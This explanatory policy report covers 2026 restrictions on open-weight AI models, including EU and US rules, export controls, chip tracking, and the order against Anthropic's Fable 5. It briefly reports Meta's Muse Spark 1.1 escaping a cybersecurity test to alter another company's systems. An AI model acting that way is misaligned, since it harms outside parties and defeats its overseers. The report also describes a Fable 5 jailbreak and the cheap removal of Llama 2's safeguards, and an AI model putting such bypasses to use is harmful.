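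By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per active weight per token of training text. K3, with 104 billion active weights, would therefore cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and large developers now often train on more than that. Qwen3 4B would need more than 400 trillion. At least for now, the Act does a fairly good job of separating models that need a server from models that run on a laptop.

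None of this forbids publication. But the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could at most close the official download page and lead European hosts to delete their copies.

### American rules in force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

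The order's section on frontier models adds that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. An official could not rely on that section to stop an American company from uploading weights, but officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic under export-control law. The earlier order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, a rule on use that applies equally to open and closed models.

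Government purchasing rules go further. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The department did not publish the order until October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models. An American supplier that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and built a tool on them would have to remove the tool from civilian agencies' systems, even if no data left the United States.

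The department's reasons apply more strongly to DeepSeek's applications than to downloaded weights. It feared that prompts typed into the applications would reach servers in China, where the Chinese government could obtain them. That is a good reason to avoid the app, but a copy of the weights on an agency's own server does not by itself send data to China. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, a risk that would extend to downloaded copies, but the evidence it cited was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

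The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued orders against DeepSeek, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek's technology. The Navy, New York, Tennessee and Virginia were among the agencies and states that had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Individuals and companies with no government contracts may still use it.

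The regulation that withdrew the 2025 export rule in November 2026 also limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need permission if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of capacity, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. They could easily serve K3 to customers, since Hyperstack ran it on 32. The rule will therefore hinder Chinese developers in training large models far more than it will hinder anyone in using them.

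### The dispute of July 2026

American officials came closest to directly restricting open weights in July 2026. K3 went on sale on 16 July and soon topped one of the leaderboards on LMArena, a site that ranks AI models, and shares in American AI companies fell.

On 21 July a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied that the company had built K3 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable in a covert, industrial-scale operation. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations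 that may not be sent controlled American goods and technology without permission.

CNN reported that several AI researchers doubted the accusation because the timing was so tight. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Anthropic released Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June and did not restore access until 1 July. Moonshot would have had about three weeks to collect the model's outputs before K3 went on sale, and much of K3's training must have been finished by then. This makes it unlikely that Fable 5 accounts for most of K3's ability, but does not rule out a smaller contribution or distillation from older Claude models.

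The two penalties Bessent mentioned would have affected American users differently. Sanctions could have barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot. An Entity List designation mainly restricts what others may send to the listed company, so it would not by itself have stopped anyone from downloading K3. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when it released its GLM-5.2 model in June under a permissive software licence.

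Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and nearly 200 startups wrote to the president on 22 July asking him not to. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

Larger companies joined in on 24 July, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it. Its signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared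 datasets and tests, and legal remedies that target unlawful distillation without restricting the technique itself. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and help defenders against cyberattacks.

The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google, which sell the main closed rivals to Anthropic's models, signed over the following weekend. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, now including Amazon and DoorDash, a food-delivery company whose use of Chinese models was under investigation in the House of Representatives. Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access to open models. Financial interest explains OpenAI's signature less easily, because cheap open models compete with its own.

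Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

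The Decoder also relayed a claim by the Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei's statement does not show whether that claim is true, since a company can seek limits on Chinese developers without seeking a ban on open weights. His chip and distillation proposals would make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor to K3 but would still let Americans download whatever the company published.

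The threats made in July had led to little by autumn. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### China's draft export controls

Publication also depends on the Chinese government, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Chinese officials had not decided whether to restrict them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not consider releasing K3 an unacceptable risk.

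On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions that require a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the proposed controls cover AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and programming interfaces.

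The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. K3 is clearly exempt. An unpublished model seems to need the simpler licence if it falls under one of the listed categories. If so, Chinese officials could refuse the licence before anyone downloads the model.

Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register the transfer before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or pass control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk points out that what counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting gallium. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim system has evidently not stopped open releases.

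### Congress in November 2026

The House investigation that involved DoorDash began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The two Republican chairmen leading it, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published their findings on 20 November. They reported that Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere had built its main model on a Moonshot model, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families.

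In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment despite warnings, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

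The chairmen's report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for Chinese models. The chairmen also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the report as cautioning American companies against Chinese models, but its proposed bans cover only government and critical infrastructure. The report did not establish that the three companies' use of the models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

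Congress had enacted none of this when the report appeared, and neither it nor the administration seems to have acted on it by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was occupied mainly with chips, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Legislators from both parties were trying to add limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill. On 23 November the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so neither Garbarino nor Moolenaar will lead his committee in the next Congress.

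Other bills are less severe or cover fewer people. The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill covered by SecurityWeek, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival states, with some exceptions. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

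The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would apply to developers that train the most capable models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that these developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. By December one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill.

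### How close is this to a general ban?

The rules in force fall far short of the general ban that opponents of a "war on computation" fear. They allow ordinary people to download K3 or Qwen3 4B, and most apply to large organisations that the authorities can easily find. Restrictions have also not accumulated steadily. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Trump administration abandoned the 2025 export rule, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing.

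The fear has more basis for Chinese models. Under Hawley's bill, individuals could have faced prison over software that runs on their own computers. The selective bans reported in July would have been narrower, but a ban on all Chinese models would remove most of the open-weight models people use in practice. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2026, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Americans could still have used Amazon's Ergo, but they would have fallen about three months further behind.

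Some controls have also expanded as critics predict. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department used to tell companies that renting out computing power was not an export, but it now regulates some rentals under export law. The House chairmen want to extend the restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers. The existing order already requires contractors to civilian agencies to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in their government work, and to report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

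## Would enforcing a restriction mean monitoring computers and networks?

Most restrictions on open weights would require a government to watch companies rather than the public. It would need to monitor private computers only if it wanted to stop people from keeping and running models already in circulation. Even then, the amount of monitoring would depend on how many violations it was willing to tolerate.

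Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam (2026) partly answers this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control once the weights are public, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something most users have to go through, such as a cloud company or a chip supplier. Whether a model has one depends largely on the hardware it needs.

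### How many chips a model needs

The Kimi K3 download is 1,560 gigabytes, and all of it has to fit in fast memory. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so K3 needs at least six B300s. K3 needs more chips if they are older models with less memory.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Minimum to hold K3 | Chips in a working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
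| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |

Working setups use more chips than the minimum because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and because data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight B200s hold 1,440 gigabytes, slightly less than K3's file, so the model needs a second server.

Qwen3 4B takes up 2 gigabytes, a sixteenth of a 32-gigabyte laptop's memory. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 would also fit, at about 13.5 gigabytes with 4 bits per weight. K3 would fill the memory of 49 such laptops. A government looking for who could run K3 could therefore start with the owners and renters of data-centre chips, but for the two Qwen models it would have to start with almost everyone who owns a computer.

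### The developer before release

To test models before release, officials need to know who is training large models and what the finished models can do. They can get this information from a few companies. They don't need information about users, because the models haven't been released yet.

The American voluntary testing programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) wants to include them in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. One of his examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less carefully.

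The information at risk here is mostly commercial. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that details of how a company trained its model could leak from a regulator to competitors or foreign rivals. Such a leak could be expensive for the company but would reveal little about the public.

Testing before release is the only measure that can stop a dangerous model before anyone has a copy, but it works only on developers who obey the government requiring it. The United States cannot force Moonshot to submit a model, although MacCarthy suggests making tests a condition of access to the American market. Users can also change a model after its release. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU, so a useful test would have to measure what a model can do with its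 safeguards removed. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors.

Some dangerous models may be too small to attract notice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. At 40% of capacity, 32 H100s would perform that many operations in about 90 days, which would cost roughly $140,000 at Hyperstack's price. A regulator who wanted to know about every such project would have to question many universities and small companies.

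### Websites that host the files

Hugging Face and similar sites publish their files openly, so officials can look for a banned model without searching anyone's computer. An exact copy is easy to recognise by its digital fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file, but a modified model has a different fingerprint. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models and that its users were increasingly making modified versions. But fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values, so a site could often recognise a modified version by comparing its weights with the original's.

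Removing a public file affects the person who uploaded it and the people who wanted it, but exposes nothing private. If officials demanded the download records for K3, however, they would learn who had downloaded it, and most of those would be researchers, businesses and curious people.

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes. An article in Just Security likewise predicts that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective". MacCarthy replies that most people would still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or use a model on an American company's servers, and that US law can reach both. He compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

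If copies remained on foreign sites, a government could order internet providers to block those sites, as the Stop Online Piracy Act would have done for pirated films. It could also try to detect the downloads. Encryption hides the content of a download but not its size. K3 might stand out because it would take about 35 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, but Qwen3 4B would take less than three minutes and look like a short video. Blocking and detection both require providers to examine their customers' traffic, which is the network monitoring that critics fear.

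A state can ban files for decades without scanning every device, but the ban gives people a reason to ask for scanning, as the law on child sexual abuse images shows. Americans have long faced prison for possessing such images, yet federal law requires online services only to report those they find, not to search for them. Police rely on these reports and on warrants. But demands for more searching have persisted. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones before they were uploaded to iCloud, then dropped it after protests about privacy. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to look for such material in private messages.

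### Cloud providers and their customers

A company that sells access to K3 knows which model it is running, so a government can forbid it to offer K3 without learning anything about its customers. Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse.

Companies that rent out bare GPUs generally don't know what their customers run on them, and customers expect them not to look. Sastry and colleagues propose identity checks for very large customers, like the checks banks make on people opening accounts. Their example is a customer buying enough computing for 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost at least $100 million in 2024. The provider could recognise such a customer from the number and type of chips, the hours of use and how the chips were connected, without reading the customer's data.

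The Biden administration proposed reporting rules for cloud companies, but they never took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in limiting remote access to advanced chips. One reason is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's finding that Chinese companies use the cloud to get around chip export controls. A bill that has passed the House would let the Commerce Department license remote access more broadly than the department's November rule does, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

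Checks designed to find large training projects would miss nearly everyone who uses a finished model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 208 billion operations for K3. A user would have to generate about 480 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The cluster of 16 H200s that produced 147 tokens a second would need about 100,000 years to generate that many.

To find people running K3 on rented chips, a government would have to extend identity checks to anyone renting eight GPUs, including many startups and university laboratories. To learn which model these customers were using, it would also need the cloud provider to inspect their work. Such a rule would still miss people using foreign clouds.

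The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreigners, including those in the United States. As Khawam explains, the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A company facing another order based on nationality would have to check every customer's identity or cut off access for everyone.

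### Chip sales and location checks

Export law requires sellers of advanced chips to know who the buyer is, but smugglers exploit what happens after the sale. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which the US Justice Department broke up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the responsible office in the Commerce Department has very limited resources and must follow sales through many countries and companies.

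The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips sent abroad with a way to check that they have not gone to a forbidden country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. Officials could choose among methods such as inspections, company statements and electronic location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress usually passes that act, but had not yet done so.

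In an electronic check, a server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

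The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware but would probably still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Rehman is concerned about the inspections because the bill calls for periodic visits, and surprise visits would be harder to prepare for.

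A location check reveals roughly where a company keeps its chips, but not what model they are running or what anyone has typed into it. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill also bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", meaning hardware that stops working on command or outside an approved area. The Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location checks would not enable government surveillance, and that seems right for this simple kind of check. But the checks would do little to limit open weights, since a chip in a permitted country could still run K3.

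Gomes favours much more powerful hardware. One design, FlexHEG, would put a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on the chip's use. Under Gomes's proposal, chips would report regularly to an authority and lose some capabilities if they missed a report. The most capable models could run only on registered installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying. Applying this last rule to K3 would largely undo the release of its weights. It would also produce the kind of computer Doctorow warned about, although at first only in data centres. Existing chips would remain outside the system for years.

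### The risks of governing AI through chips

Sastry and colleagues support many uses of compute governance but acknowledge that it could threaten civil liberties. People use computers in nearly every part of their lives, so records of what they compute could reveal their health, politics or private interests. The records would also attract hackers, as would any switch that could turn chips off remotely.

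They also worry that a company might persuade officials to deny computing power to its competitors, or that a government might use its control to suppress dissent. Gomes cites a 2024 warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that governments would probably find new uses for such controls once they had them.

The five safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend are:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not designed for AI.
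2. Use methods that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
4. Review regularly which technologies need control.
5. Set legal limits on officials' powers and the procedures they must follow.

The second safeguard might let a chip report to a regulator only whether a computation had followed the rules. The first does the most to protect the public. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government that limited its controls to those chips would leave nearly every computer alone. But it could not control models like Qwen3 4B this way, as Sastry and colleagues recognise. They add that AI chips and consumer chips may become harder to separate.

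### Business users

Rules on business use rely on contracts, purchasing records and audits. Officials need to know which models a product contains, and the company selling it has to find out. This information concerns the business and its suppliers. Companies comply largely because they fear losing contracts.

Companies may go further than the law requires. The National Law Review warns businesses subject to export controls that how they interact with a Chinese model can itself put them at risk of breaking the law. SiliconANGLE wrote that an Entity List designation would effectively have banned American companies from using a Chinese developer's models without a licence. A designation alone would not have done that, but a cautious legal department might well have forbidden the models anyway.

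These rules don't work well against a supplier who hides where a model came from, or against employees who ignore their employer. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. To stop this, an employer would have to monitor staff computers. This intrudes on employees, though it happens on the employer's own equipment and the state doesn't need to see the results.

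### Private machines

Even researchers find it hard to learn how widely people use open-weight models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). To enforce a ban on possession, a government would have to find out what is on people's own computers.

Police could search computers for the model during an investigation, with a warrant, as they already do for illegal images. These searches would expose suspects who had kept a copy, and would probably persuade most businesses and law-abiding people to delete theirs. They would miss nearly everyone who kept a copy quietly and gave the police no other reason to search.

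To catch those people, a government would need the kind of control Doctorow predicted, such as requiring every computer to have a scanner that its owner could not remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists keeping sensitive data on the user's premises as a benefit of open weights. A scanner that recorded what a model was doing could expose that data, such as a doctor's notes or a lawyer's drafts. Even a scanner that looked only for model files would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one machine in 10,000, a country with 200 million computers would have 20,000 false alarms.

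### From data centres to homes

If a government banned models as capable as K3 and never changed the limit, the ban would at first apply only to models that need a data centre. Later it would also apply to smaller models with the same abilities.

Prices are already falling quickly. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the decline at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, output as good as K3's, which cost $15 per million tokens in July 2026, would cost about $1.15 a year later and 9 cents after two years.

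Lower prices alone do not move AI into people's homes. A customer who pays 9 cents still sends text to a company that can keep records and refuse service. Chips are also getting cheaper much more slowly than answers. Hardware costs have fallen by about 30% a year, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Gomes quotes. If rental prices fell as fast, the 32 H100s that cost Hyperstack's customers $64 an hour would still cost about $11 an hour after five years.

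For private use, memory matters more. If a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could spare 24 for a model, it could hold 48 billion weights at 4 bits each. To run a model as capable as K3 on that laptop, developers would have to match K3 with about one fifty-eighth as many weights. They have managed similar reductions before. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

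The closed models had reached K3's level by about April 2026. If the same delay applied, a gaming card could match K3 by April 2027. The wait will probably be longer, because test scores tend to overstate open models' abilities and Mozilla's September figures showed a wide gap between the best single-GPU model and the leader. Even a three-year delay would be short compared with how long a law usually stays in force.

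Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed for the best models keeps growing, so a government could raise the limit to keep it applying only to data centres. But the limit would then stop covering models with K3's abilities just as more people became able to use them, which makes little sense if those abilities were the reason for the limit.

### Could a technology justify mass surveillance?

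Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) argues that enforcing a restriction could mean monitoring computers and networks. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never putting any back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 of them in a world of 8 billion, and punishing them afterwards would not save anyone.

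Bostrom concludes that in such a world only extremely effective preventive policing could avert disaster. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors for forbidden activity and alerts human officers. He doesn't recommend introducing the tags now, and he acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant, but he argues that refusing surveillance would be worse in some conceivable circumstances.

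One objection is that the argument depends on a black ball existing. An AI model that explains how to make a weapon is not itself a weapon, and its user may still need materials, equipment and skill. Governments can control some of those without watching everyone. Another objection is that the surveillance could itself be dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a lasting world dictatorship would also be a global catastrophe, and that better surveillance would make one harder to overthrow. The system would have to cover every country, or people could build the weapon wherever it did not operate. Thierer doubts that enough governments would take part.

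These objections show how much someone would have to prove before applying Bostrom's conditional claim to open weights, though they do not refute the claim itself. A government can accept that some people will get away with fraud or ordinary computer crime, as it does with other crimes. Only a model that let a few people cause mass death would come close to Bostrom's case, and by his reasoning an ordinary ban on downloading it would not be enough.

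### Does restriction push AI use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may leave governments knowing less about how people use AI. People would move from services that authorities can partly audit to foreign providers, smuggled chips and their own machines. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already make it easy to run compressed models at home.

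This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The smuggling cases show that buyers evade limits on chips. The Gartner survey is about employees using public AI services against company rules. Hugging Face grew while open weights were mostly unrestricted, so its growth can't show what a restriction would do. None of this evidence compares a model's use before and after a government restricted it. Gomes also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the benefit.

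A restriction's effect on what officials can observe would probably depend on the size of the model. Few users of K3 could move it to a private machine, so most would switch to another model or to a foreign host. American officials could no longer observe those who moved to a foreign host, though the host could. MacCarthy also regards offshore companies as the main gap in enforcement and proposes cooperating with China to close it. Officials already can't observe people who run Qwen3 4B on a laptop, but a restriction might increase their number.

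### Which restrictions need surveillance of the public?

| Restriction | Main source of information | Monitoring of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers | None |
| Removal from hosting sites | Public files | None, unless officials collect download records |
| Blocking of foreign download sites | Internet providers | Some, because providers must check customers' traffic |
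| Ban on selling access to a model | Hosting companies | None |
| Identity checks on very large chip rentals | Cloud providers | None; the customers are large organisations |
| Ban on running a model on rented chips | Cloud providers | Extensive for people who rent chips |
| Location checks on exported chips | Exporters and data centres | None |
| Limits on government and business use | Contracts and audits | None by the state, though employers may monitor staff |
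| Possession ban enforced with warrants | Police investigations | Limited to suspects |
| Possession ban enforced before any suspicion | Private machines | General |

Most of the restrictions governments have adopted do not require surveillance, but a strict ban on possession would. A ban on downloads would also require it if the government refused to tolerate foreign copies, because it would then have to start examining internet traffic. For a model as large as K3, officials could achieve a good deal by working only through hosts and cloud companies. Once a laptop can do the same work, they will have to choose between tolerating private use and inspecting private machines.

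## Would restrictions give governments more control over the AI that people rely on?

Governments can already control closed models by giving orders to the companies that run them. In June 2026, for example, an order in a letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models for all users. Restricting open weights would add to that control if it left people with fewer alternatives when a government gave such an order.

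A closed model answers a request only if the provider's software accepts it, based on the account and model named in the request. A change to that software affects every customer at once, so an official can reach all of them through one company. The official could tell the company to switch the model off, restrict who may use it, change its answers, or hand over records of what people typed. A government can have some of these powers without the others. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want the power to switch a model off, but would have little use for control over what it says about elections, which a censor would want most.

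### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their later versions, they were one underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, while a few trusted partners got the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) includes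 the log of a script that sent a greeting about once a minute to Fable 5, one of the two models. Fable 5 was still replying just before 9:58 pm, but at 9:59 the script received an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn product. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses with Fable 5 built into their software risked interruptions even if all their staff were American.

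Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention cybersecurity, which dominated the administration's public explanation. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company,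 according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

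Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter to Lutnick, and the company reports that government testers called Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said letters imposing such orders do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

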